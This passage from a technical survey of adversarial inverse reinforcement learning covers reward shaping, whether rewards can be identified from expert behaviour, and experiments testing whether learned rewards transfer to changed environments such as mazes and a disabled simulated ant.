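f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s)

The reward is flat because f and −log π cancel, but f itself is not flat, so removing −log π leaves a function that can train a new learner. For the robot, f is −0.29 for steering and −1.39 for coasting. These values match the reward in the theory behind GAIL.

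This f is also the expert's soft advantage function, which measures how good an action is relative to the overall value of the state. A soft-optimal expert acts with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), so log π_E(a|s) equals the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) gives the version for an entropy bonus with weight α, in which f recovers the advantage divided by α, up to a constant. The scale of f therefore depends on how much weight the expert's model gives to randomness.

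Moving from trajectories to single steps needs its own justification. Kang points out that reducing the trajectory classifier to one step does not yield AIRL's formula, because an exact single-step classifier would have to account for all the times and histories that could produce the same step. Kang therefore calls AIRL's version a local surrogate, which is useful because it gives the policy the right objective and the discriminator a gradient of the right form.

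Gleave and Toyer prove a related result for undiscounted tasks with deterministic dynamics. If f is the advantage function for some reward, and the policy is soft-optimal for that reward, then the discriminator's gradient is half the gradient of maximum entropy IRL. In that case, each update raises f on the expert's data and lowers it on the learner's. However, they warn that f may never be an advantage function during training. The theorem helps explain why AIRL often works but doesn't prove that it converges.

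Even a perfect f is only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is less than the name "inverse reinforcement learning" suggests. A GAIL policy that matches the expert gives the same probabilities. Kang notes that economists already obtain them from observed choices with a method Hotz and Miller published in 1993. Behavioural cloning also estimates them directly.

A new learner can infer from such a reward which actions the expert preferred, but not why. For the robot, f equals the earlier reward of 1.10 for each steering action, apart from a constant, and that reward fails when the steering works backwards. This is why Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily entangled reward. The full version of AIRL adds to f a shaping term meant to separate the goal from the dynamics.

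### What f equals before the match

The identity f = log π_E holds only when learner and expert visit the same states equally often. To see why, set AIRL's discriminator equal to the best possible one. The odds D/(1 − D) are exp f/π(a|s) for the first and the density ratio for the second. Writing each occupancy as state visits times action probability gives

exp f(s,a) / π(a|s) = ρ_E(s) π_E(a|s) / (ρ_π(s) π(a|s))

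where ρ_E(s) and ρ_π(s) are the discounted visits to state s, scaled to sum to one. The learner's action probability cancels, leaving

exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s) × ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)

The trajectory version doesn't have the extra factor, because π(τ) covers all the learner's choices that led to each state. The single-step version includes only the probability of the current action, so f must account for every other difference between the learner and the expert, including how often the learner reaches each state. Ni and colleagues argue that f is not a fixed reward function during training because it depends on the current policy in this way.

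The next table gives f for the same three learners as before.

| State and action | Learner steers 50% of the time | Learner steers 75% | Learner steers 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line, steer | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.43 |
| On the line, coast | −1.10 | −1.39 | −1.53 |
| Off the line, steer | −0.98 | −0.29 | 0.63 |
| Off the line, coast | −2.08 | −1.39 | −0.47 |
| New robot's steering rate | 87% | 75% | 56% |

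Within each state, f always scores steering 1.10 higher than coasting, which is the expert's true preference, but the differences in f between states depend on the learner. When the learner steers 90% of the time, f is higher off the line than on it, because this learner is off the line less often than the expert. A new robot trained on this f would steer only 56% of the time, which is still much closer to the expert than the 13% that results from the plain logit. When the learner matches the expert, training on f gives the correct 75%.

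The identity also assumes that the network can represent the best discriminator, and it covers only states that appear in the training data. Suppose the expert always steers and the learner has learned to do the same. Neither is ever off the line, so the data no longer contain information about f off the line. The network still outputs a number there, but it is an extrapolation. A new robot that starts with random actions will leave the line and receive that number as its reward.

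### Rewards that forget earlier policies

Fu and colleagues observe in the appendix to their paper that IRL methods commonly learn rewards that explain behaviour only near the current policy, because the reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier policy. The final reward overfits to samples from the current iteration and is hard to optimise from scratch.

Hopper shows how forgetting can happen. Early learners fall over, and the discriminator learns to give falling a low f. Later learners stay upright, so falls disappear from the learner's data, and the expert's data never contained any. The network's weights keep changing to fit the new data, and nothing keeps f low in the states that precede a fall. A new learner visits these states early in training, although the finished policy never does.

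To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. On Ant, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, each iteration collects 10,000 steps, so the discriminator learns from about 200,000 steps of recent behaviour. They expect this to help only somewhat, and in a long training run the earliest mistakes still drop out of the data well before the end.

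Keeping old samples also creates a small inconsistency if the formula for D uses only the current policy's π(a|s), because most of the samples come from other policies. The error shrinks as the policy converges. For guided cost learning on robots, Finn and colleagues mention the more consistent option of computing the density from a mixture of the past policies.

Ni and colleagues tested whether a new learner could use the finished rewards. They trained each method with one demonstration, then trained a new policy from scratch on the reward it had learned. On HalfCheetah, the new policy reached −0.03 of the expert's return with AIRL's reward, 0.96 with maximum entropy IRL's, and 1.02 with that of their own method, f-IRL, which trains a reward function separate from the discriminator. Across all four tasks, policies trained on f-IRL's rewards reached between 0.82 and 1.02 of the expert's return.

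The AIRL result is weak evidence about forgetting, however. In Ni and colleagues' version of AIRL, the original learner reached only 0.19 of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and almost nothing on the other three tasks, so there was little good behaviour for its reward to reproduce. AIRL matched the expert on HalfCheetah in Fu and colleagues' experiments, which used 50 demonstrations and a different reinforcement learning algorithm. A fair test of forgetting would involve retraining from scratch on the reward from a successful run.

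## Reward shaping and the separation of goals from dynamics

A learned reward can train a new learner perfectly in the original environment and still fail when the dynamics change. The cause is potential-based shaping, which moves reward from one step to another without changing which policy is best. Demonstrations from a single environment aren't enough to determine how much shaping a learned reward contains. AIRL tries to remove the shaping from the reward by modeling it with a separate term in the discriminator.

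### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

A potential Φ assigns a number to every state. Shaping adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the optimal policy stays the same whatever Φ is. The added terms cancel in pairs along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

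= −Φ(s₀)

Over a trajectory, the shaping terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the policy can't affect. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, with or without an entropy bonus. If an episode stops in state s_T, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) also remains, so Φ has to be zero there or the episode has to continue in an absorbing state. As Fu and colleagues explain, shaping is also the only kind of added term guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown.

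The line-following robot receives a reward of 1.37 for each step that begins on the line. If Φ is 1.37 on the line and 0 off it, subtracting Φ(s) cancels this reward, and adding 0.8 × Φ(s′) leaves a shaped reward of 1.10 for each step that ends on the line.

Steering always takes the robot to the line, so a learner could assign the reward of 1.10 to steering instead of to reaching the line. The two rewards are equal on every step the robot can take, so they can't be distinguished using data from this robot. If the steering were wired backwards, only the reward for reaching the line would still keep the robot on it.

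Any shaping term stored as a function of state and action depends on the dynamics under which it was computed. If action a in state s leads to T(s,a), the stored term is γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s). When the dynamics change, the term still contains the potential of the state that the action previously led to. The terms along a trajectory then no longer cancel, and the best policy can change.

### The three-state example

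Fu and colleagues demonstrate the failure with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The only action from A or B leads back to S. The true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, with no discounting. The table shows the effect of a potential that is 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B.

| Step | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
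|---|---|---|---|
| S to A, by action a | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| S to B, by action b | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A back to S | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| B back to S | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Both rewards favour choosing action a every time, and both give 1 per round trip. The shaped reward may be easier to learn from because it comes at the moment of choice instead of one step later.

If the two actions are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the true reward favours b. The shaped reward is stored by state and action, so it still gives +1 for a, and the learner keeps going to B forever. On each round trip, it gets +1 from the shaped reward and −1 from the true reward.

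Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a true reward and a set of dynamics, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics in the set. The shaped reward above is entangled because it gives the wrong behaviour after the swap, even though it works under the original dynamics.

### Why one environment cannot reveal the potential

More demonstrations don't help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that an observer knows the dynamics and a soft-optimal expert's policy exactly. They prove that the observer can pick any function v of the state and find a reward that explains the policy and has v as its value function. With an entropy weight of 1, that reward is

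r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

This reward is log π_E plus a shaping term with Φ = −v. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. The n numbers left free correspond to the values of v, one for each state.

The table gives three of the rewards that explain a robot steering 75% of the time. They differ in v(on) − v(off), which is how much more the expert values being on the line than off it. The last row shows how often a soft-optimal robot with backward steering would steer under each reward.

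| State and action | Difference 0 | Difference 1.37 | Difference −1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line, steer | −0.29 | −0.01 | −0.56 |
| On the line, coast | −1.39 | −0.01 | −2.76 |
| Off the line, steer | −0.29 | −1.39 | 0.81 |
| Off the line, coast | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Steering rate with backward steering | 75% | 25% | 96% |

The middle column equals the reward for being on the line plus a constant. The left column is log π_E, the function that AIRL's unrestricted f converges to. It corresponds to an expert who values all states equally and so gains nothing by looking ahead. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume such an expert.

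An expert that always takes the single best action reveals even less about the reward. Cao and colleagues point out that any positive reward for the expert's action, with zero for all others, would then explain the behaviour. The ambiguity remains when states and actions are continuous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, a soft-optimal expert determines the reward only up to shaping and up to changes on state-action pairs that the expert never visits.

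### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Only the middle column of the last table gives both actions in a state the same reward. A reward that depends only on the state has nowhere to store what an action used to do. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two trained functions:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The discriminator otherwise keeps the same formula, but it now also takes the next state as input. The function g is the candidate reward, and γh(s′) − h(s) is a shaping term that can represent the part of the expert's advantage that g cannot. After training, the user discards h and trains the new learner on g alone.

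Under the right conditions, g equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each up to a constant. The proof has four steps:

1. When the learner matches a soft-optimal expert and the discriminator is optimal, f equals the expert's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), as in the simpler version of AIRL.
2. If the true reward depends only on the state and each action has one certain outcome, this advantage equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).
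3. For every possible step from s to s′, then, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Rearranging gives γ[h(s′) − V(s′)] = [r(s) − V(s)] − [g(s) − h(s)]. The right-hand side doesn't involve s′, so h − V must be the same for all the states that can follow s.
4. If chains of such equalities connect all the states, h − V is a single constant c. Substituting h = V + c into the equation in step 3 gives g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

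For the robot, f must be −0.29 when the next state is on the line and −1.39 when it is off. Only γh(s′) can produce this difference of 1.10, so h is 1.10/0.8 = 1.37 higher on the line than off it. The values of f are the same from both starting states, so g must also be 1.37 higher on the line to cancel −h(s), which means AIRL recovers the reward for being on the line.

Fu and colleagues tested the result on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. With g restricted to states, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it under new dynamics was optimal. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage instead, and a policy trained on that under the new dynamics did only slightly better than random actions. The shaping term alone therefore doesn't disentangle the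 reward. If g can depend on actions, it can equal log π_E while h stays at zero, and the discriminator's objective doesn't favor any other split.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The true reward depends only on the state.
2. The dynamics are deterministic.
3. All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Fu and colleagues call this the decomposability condition.
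4. The expert is soft-optimal.
5. The learner matches the expert and the discriminator is optimal, including on every step the environment allows.

The most serious problem is a true reward that depends on actions, because AIRL can then recover the wrong reward while fitting the data perfectly. If the designer gives a reward of 1.10 for steering everywhere, the expert again steers 75% of the time, and AIRL again recovers a reward for being on the line. On a new robot whose steering works backward, the designer would still want steering 75% of the time, but the recovered reward makes the robot steer 25% of the time.

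Some expert behaviour rules out a state-only reward. According to Cao and colleagues, such a reward exists exactly when a single value function can explain the expert's preference between actions in every state. For the robot, the log odds of steering must equal 0.8 × [v(on) − v(off)] in both states. If the expert steers 75% of the time on the line and 90% off it, v(on) − v(off) would have to be 1.37 on the line and 2.75 off it, so no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the value function with the smallest squared error in these equations, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

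The restriction can also hurt ordinary imitation. On HalfCheetah, Fu and colleagues' learner scored 892 with a state-only g, less than half its score when the reward could also depend on the action. On Swimmer, the restriction made almost no difference. Fu and colleagues didn't test what caused the gap on HalfCheetah, but a true reward that penalizes effort would have this effect.

The three-state example shows why states must be linked. S can lead to A or B, which links those two, but A and B lead only to S, so S is linked to neither. AIRL could therefore return rewards of 1, 0 and −2 for S, A and B in place of the true 0, 1 and −1. A round trip still earns 1 through A and −1 through B, so the expert's behaviour fits both sets of rewards. If a new environment also lets the learner wait in S, waiting earns nothing under the true reward but 1 per step under the recovered reward g, twice the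 rate of the trip through A. A learner trained on g would never leave S. If waiting had been possible during the demonstrations, S could have led to all three states, which would have linked them and prevented the problem.

The theorem fails when outcomes are random. When the learner matches the expert, the best f equals log π_E(a|s) whatever state follows, but with a state-only g, f depends on the action only through the next state. If steering and coasting can both lead off the line, f would need two values for the same pair of states. Fu and colleagues say that f can instead be viewed as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, a weaker claim than the exact recovery they prove for deterministic dynamics.

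Linked states are also not enough to determine a state-only reward when outcomes are random, although Fu and colleagues state a more general theorem that does not require deterministic dynamics. Cao and colleagues give a counterexample with only one action, which can lead from any state to any other. All the states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behavior gives no information about the reward. Their corrected theorem covers deterministic environments and random ones in which each state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states. In those environments, a soft-optimal expert's behavior determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

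### A proposed test for large environments

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the decomposability condition too restrictive and hard to verify. They propose a different condition. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that one state follows another under the expert's policy, I the identity matrix and |S| the number of states. They argue that a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics exactly when

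rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where the rank counts the linearly independent rows. Nobody usually knows P, so they model it as a random matrix with no structure. As the number of states grows, one singular value of P − I is zero and the rest approach 1, which gives the required rank with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agreed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL's framework is not to blame for poor transfer, and they blame the reinforcement learning algorithm used with it.

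The random-matrix result doesn't support that conclusion, because the rank condition is not sufficient. In the three-state example, P − I has the required rank of 2, but the reward of 1, 0 and −2 explains the expert's behaviour as well as the true reward does. The one-action counterexample also meets the condition. Most environments do, because the rank is |S| − 1 whenever there is only one region of the environment where the expert can settle permanently.

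The error comes from an equation for b, the difference between the learned and true rewards. If f now stands for the potential that separates them, then b(s) = γE[f(s′)] − f(s) for every action. Zhang and colleagues average this equation over the expert's actions and show that f is constant when b is zero. But b is the unknown error, so setting it to zero assumes that the learned reward is already correct. Averaging also discards the fact that the equation holds for each action separately, which Cao and colleagues' condition uses by comparing the actions with each other. Whether the choice of algorithm affects transfer is a separate question that only experiments can answer.

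### Experts in more than one environment

Rewards that depend on actions need a different source of information, such as a second expert who has the same goal but drives the robot with backward steering. The last row of the table of three rewards gives the predicted rate at which this expert will steer under each reward. A rate of 25% means the reward is for being on the line, while 75% means it is for steering, which AIRL would have missed.

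Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can be recovered up to a constant from the behavior of two soft-optimal experts who share it, if their environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping. The reward can't be identified if, apart from trivial cases, one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same shaped reward.

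Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, they place I − γT_a beside I − γT′_a, where T_a and T′_a are the transition probability matrices of the first and second environments, and then stack the results for all actions. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The unknowns are the 2|S| entries of the two experts' value functions, and the required rank is one less because no behaviour can reveal the constant. For the robot with normal and backward steering, the rank is 3, as required.

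The second environment can have the same dynamics if its expert has a different discount factor. With γ = 0.4 instead of 0.8, an expert rewarded for being on the line steers only 63% of the time, because the reward for reaching the line comes one step later. An expert rewarded for steering still steers 75% of the time. Cao and colleagues show that a known deadline can serve the same purpose when rewards don't change over time. On its last step, an expert rewarded for being on the line gains nothing by steering, so it chooses at random, while one rewarded for steering still prefers to steer.

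Some parts of a reward can't be identified from any number of experts. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose next value depends only on its current value. Extra reward on windy days never affects the robot's choices, because the robot can't change the wind. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot can't control the wind, so they also derive a condition for transfer to one new environment. Transfer is guaranteed if an expert there would add no further information about the reward, which they check by comparing ranks. In a grid world with wind, four experts under different wind distributions were enough to train an optimal policy for other distributions, although the reward remained undetermined.

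### When the environments are too similar

A rank condition gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes exact knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that it can mislead when the learner has only demonstrations. The paper's example has two states and two actions, with a true reward of 1 in one state. In the first environment, actions do not affect the next state. In the second, one action in one state changes the next-state probabilities by a small amount β.

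The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, both experts act almost at random, and the true reward with its sign reversed fits their behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does. In a third environment, where the learner can choose whether to stay in the rewarded state, a soft-optimal learner stays 66% of the time under the true reward and 36% under the reversed one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The shaping terms of each environment form a flat subspace within the space of all rewards, and two experts leave only the overlap undetermined. If the subspaces cross at a wide angle, a reward that nearly fits both experts must be close to the true one. At a narrow angle, it can be far away. If both experts are within ε of optimal for the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

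ε / (C × sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the problem and θ is the second "principal angle" between the subspaces. The first angle is always zero, because all environments share the constant rewards. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times larger. The bound is also pessimistic, since with ordinary entropy 1/C can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and it gets worse as the expert becomes more deterministic.

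Experiments in grid worlds tested the prediction with one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger wind widened the angle between the two environments and improved transfer to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

The proven guarantee for a reward learned from one expert is more limited. The reward transfers approximately to dynamics close to the original, with an error that depends on the largest angle between the old and new environments. A small change in friction may therefore be safe for an unrestricted reward, even though backward steering is not.

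### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

If some environments reveal more about the expert's reward than others, a learner limited to a few demonstrations should choose which environments to watch the expert in. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for cases where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

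Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal. It first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the weights. It then calculates how strongly the optimal policy in each environment would respond to changes in the weights. A strong response to certain weights means that demonstrations there would be informative about them. The method requests the next demonstration in the environment where it expects to learn most about the weights that are still uncertain.

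Villin and colleagues prove that, after an initial phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of that phase. In a new environment, a further error can remain if behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations from the same environments cannot reduce this error.

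The experiments used sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100. Lower is better. In an evenly varied set, all the environments differ strongly from each other, while an unevenly varied set also contains some that are nearly redundant.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
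|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after an initial phase | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Active choice helped mainly in the uneven sets, where taking the environments in turn wastes demonstrations on redundant ones. With a single environment, new policies trained on the IRL reward, which could depend on actions, did worse than a cloned policy that ignored the change in dynamics, and GAIL's reward did worst of all. Without a restriction on the reward or a second environment, inferring the expert's goal gave no advantage over copying its actions.

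In 100 random mazes, active choice without the initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

All these experiments with several experts used small environments with finitely many states, and Villin and colleagues' method has to train a separate optimal policy for each environment. For larger problems, they suggest representing the reward with a neural network and using its last hidden layer as the known features.

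## Tests of whether AIRL rewards transfer

AIRL's theorem assumes a perfect discriminator and a true reward that depends only on the state. No trained discriminator is perfect, and most simulated walking tasks also penalise large actions. Experiments therefore have to show how well the learned rewards transfer. The usual test has four steps:

1. Train AIRL on demonstrations in one environment.
2. Freeze the learned reward and discard the learner's policy.
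3. Change the environment and train a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward.
4. Score the new policy with the true reward, which AIRL never received.

Two other scores help to interpret the result. The score of a policy trained on the true reward in the changed environment shows what was achievable, and the score of the old policy, run there without retraining, shows how much the change affects performance.

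*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains that the test can mislead. A good reward fails if the reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't maximise it, and a bad reward passes if its errors don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The new policy still goes to A, so the error appears only where A is out of reach.

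### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in random 16-state environments, where the state-only reward transferred perfectly, and on two larger tasks. The larger tasks used simulated bodies with continuous movements, and their scores are averages over five runs.

In the first task, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. During training it had to pass a wall on the left, and for the test the researchers moved the wall so that it had to pass on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward produced policies that consistently reached the goal. New policies trained on rewards that could also depend on actions took the old route, which the wall now blocked. A copied GAIL policy scored −29.9. The trajectory-based method GAN-GCL scored −41.8 with a state-only reward and −40.2 without the restriction.

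In the second task, AIRL learned a reward from a running four-legged "ant", and the researchers then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs. The healthy ant runs sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs. The copied GAIL policy scored −58.8 and GAN-GCL scored no better than −43.4. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, using a gait that did not appear in any demonstration.

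Training on the true reward, however, gave a return of 315.5, so AIRL's reward recovered only 41% of that return. Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour their rewards produce as optimal or near-optimal, which overstates the ant result. Their comparison with GAIL also mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of retraining, because only the AIRL policy was retrained in the new body. The failure of the action-dependent AIRL reward in the maze is better evidence for the state-only restriction, since both AIRL policies were retrained there.

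### Why the ant falls short

Qureshi, Yip and Boots repeated both tasks in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) while testing their own method. In their maze, state-only AIRL scored −8.07, compared with −19.28 for the action-dependent version and −4.98 for a policy trained on the true reward. Ni and colleagues also used the disabled ant to test their own method, f-IRL. The table lists the ant results.

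| Source | Learned reward | Return on the disabled ant | Share of the true-reward return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | AIRL, state-only | 130.3 | 41% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL, state-only | 175.5 | 41% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL, state and action | 46.1 | 11% |
| Ni and colleagues | Maximum entropy IRL, state-only | 145.5 | 46% |
| Ni and colleagues | f-IRL, state-only | 141.1 | 45% |

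The first two rows agree closely, although the two teams' true-reward scores differ by more than 100 points. Ni and colleagues' paper probably took its scores for AIRL, GAIL and the true reward from Fu and colleagues' paper, so it doesn't add a third measurement of AIRL. The AIRL and true-reward scores match to the decimal, and the GAIL score is the one from the maze. Fu and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so f-IRL's 11-point lead over AIRL means little.

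Every state-only reward yields less than half of the achievable return, whichever method learned it. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to the state-only restriction. The true reward penalises high torques, and a function of the state can't represent that penalty, so the new policy moves aggressively and sometimes flips the ant over after a few steps. The pattern in the table fits their explanation, though nobody in these studies tested it by removing the torque penalty.

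The restriction worsens imitation even when the environment doesn't change. Both teams also measured how well AIRL's original learner imitated the expert. Fu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations, and Qureshi and colleagues used 20. The table gives the learner's return as a share of the expert's.

| Task | Fu, state-only | Fu, state and action | Qureshi, state-only | Qureshi, state and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
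| HalfCheetah | 49% | 102% | 6% | 85% |
| Ant | 71% | 81% | 29% | 69% |
| Swimmer | 97% | 99% | 44% | 65% |

In Qureshi and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, the restriction cut the score from 1,826.3 to 121.1. AIRL users therefore have to choose between imitating well in the original environment and having a reward that might work elsewhere.

### Retraining without changing the environment

A reward should at least work in the environment where it was learned. Ni and colleagues failed to train a new policy on AIRL's HalfCheetah reward, but this is weak evidence because the original learner had failed too. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, new policies trained on maximum entropy IRL's rewards reached 0.79 to 0.93 of the expert's return, so a reward learned from a single demonstration can be good enough to train a new policy.

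They also tried a more cautious way of reusing a reward. Instead of replacing the task's reward, they added the learned one as a potential:

r(s,a,s′) = r_task(s,a,s′) + λ × (γ r_learned(s′) − r_learned(s))

Shaping of this kind can't change which policy is best, though a flawed learned reward may slow training. The task was to find a distant goal in a square room that also contained distracting rewards. f-IRL learned its reward from a target of visiting the whole room evenly, and that reward rose with distance from the starting corner. The learner explored poorly without this reward and did better with it over a wide range of settings. GAIL's final discriminator had a different pattern, which didn't encourage even coverage. This use requires a task reward, which a pure imitation problem lacks.

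### Measuring the reward itself

Gleave and colleagues wanted to compare a learned reward with the true one without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because two rewards can differ by shaping or scale and still favour the same behaviour. Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

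A, S and S′ are an action and two states drawn independently at random. Any shaping term in R appears in these averages with the opposite sign, so it cancels. The second step computes the correlation c between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − c)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

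In the line-following robot example, the distance between rewards depends heavily on the coverage distribution. With uniform random draws, the reward of 1.37 for being on the line becomes 1.10 for ending a step on the line, minus a constant. The reward of 1.10 for steering changes only by subtracting the same constant. The two resulting rewards agree on all of the normal robot's transitions, so their distance there is 0. On transitions from the robot with backward steering the distance is 1, and on an equal mixture it is 0.71. A distance measured only in the training environment can therefore miss the entanglement that matters for transfer.

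If the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the final policies will make, a small distance guarantees a small loss, even in an environment nobody has tested. The loss is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × distance/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K grows when the policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. With γ = 0.99, the factor 16/(1 − γ) is already 1,600, so the guarantee is useful only for very small distances.

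Gleave and colleagues applied the measure to the maze with the moved wall. They compared AIRL with two methods that received labels from the true reward. One fitted a network directly to the reward's values, and the other learned from comparisons between short pieces of behaviour. The distances below use transitions from a policy that switched between an expert's actions and random ones. The new policies' returns are averages over nine runs.

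| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Original learner, training maze | New policy, training maze | New policy, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

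AIRL's original learners matched a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies couldn't be trained on AIRL's rewards even in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable along the paths the original learner took and wrong along the paths a new policy takes early in training. This is cleaner evidence than the HalfCheetah result because the original learner had succeeded. The action-dependent reward's distance of 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.6 with the true reward, so it was further from the true reward than an unrelated function would be. The state-only reward had a correlation of about 0.7, which still wasn't enough to train a new policy.

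These results contradict Fu and colleagues' success in the maze, but they come from a study of distance measures, not of AIRL. Gleave and colleagues tuned the other two methods but ran an open-source version of AIRL with mostly default settings. However, they kept the best of five AIRL training runs, which should have helped it. Their results show that AIRL can fail this way even with plentiful data (100,000 expert steps), though careful tuning might prevent it.

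The measure can also miss a bad reward. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Random movement and the expert rarely reach that spot, and the distance computed from either one's transitions was at most 0.02. The mixture of the two did reach it and gave a distance of 0.40. Policies trained on Mirage scored about −30.

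*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes another problem with EPIC. Because EPIC draws states independently, it evaluates the reward on transitions that the environment doesn't allow, where a neural network's output is arbitrary. The paper proposes DARD, a measure that uses a model of the dynamics to compare rewards only on plausible transitions. But in the point maze, neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, so noise in the learned reward affected DARD badly until the researchers made each time step five times longer. Rewards that ignore the next state, such as AIRL's state-only g, are less affected by EPIC's use of impossible transitions.

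### One algorithm to learn the reward, another to reuse it

Later researchers often ran AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus to the reward, and reported poor transfer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that using SAC makes AIRL look worse than it is. They still recommend SAC for imitation alone. With several policy updates after each discriminator update, it came close to the expert on four locomotion tasks and learned faster than the on-policy algorithm PPO. Ni and colleagues' version of AIRL also used SAC but failed at imitation despite extensive tuning, so implementation details evidently matter a great deal.

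For transfer, Zhang and colleagues recommend learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC. They tested all four combinations of the two algorithms on five changes:

- the original change to the maze, from a passage on one side to a passage on the other
- from the original maze to a more complicated one
- from a maze of intermediate difficulty to the same complicated one
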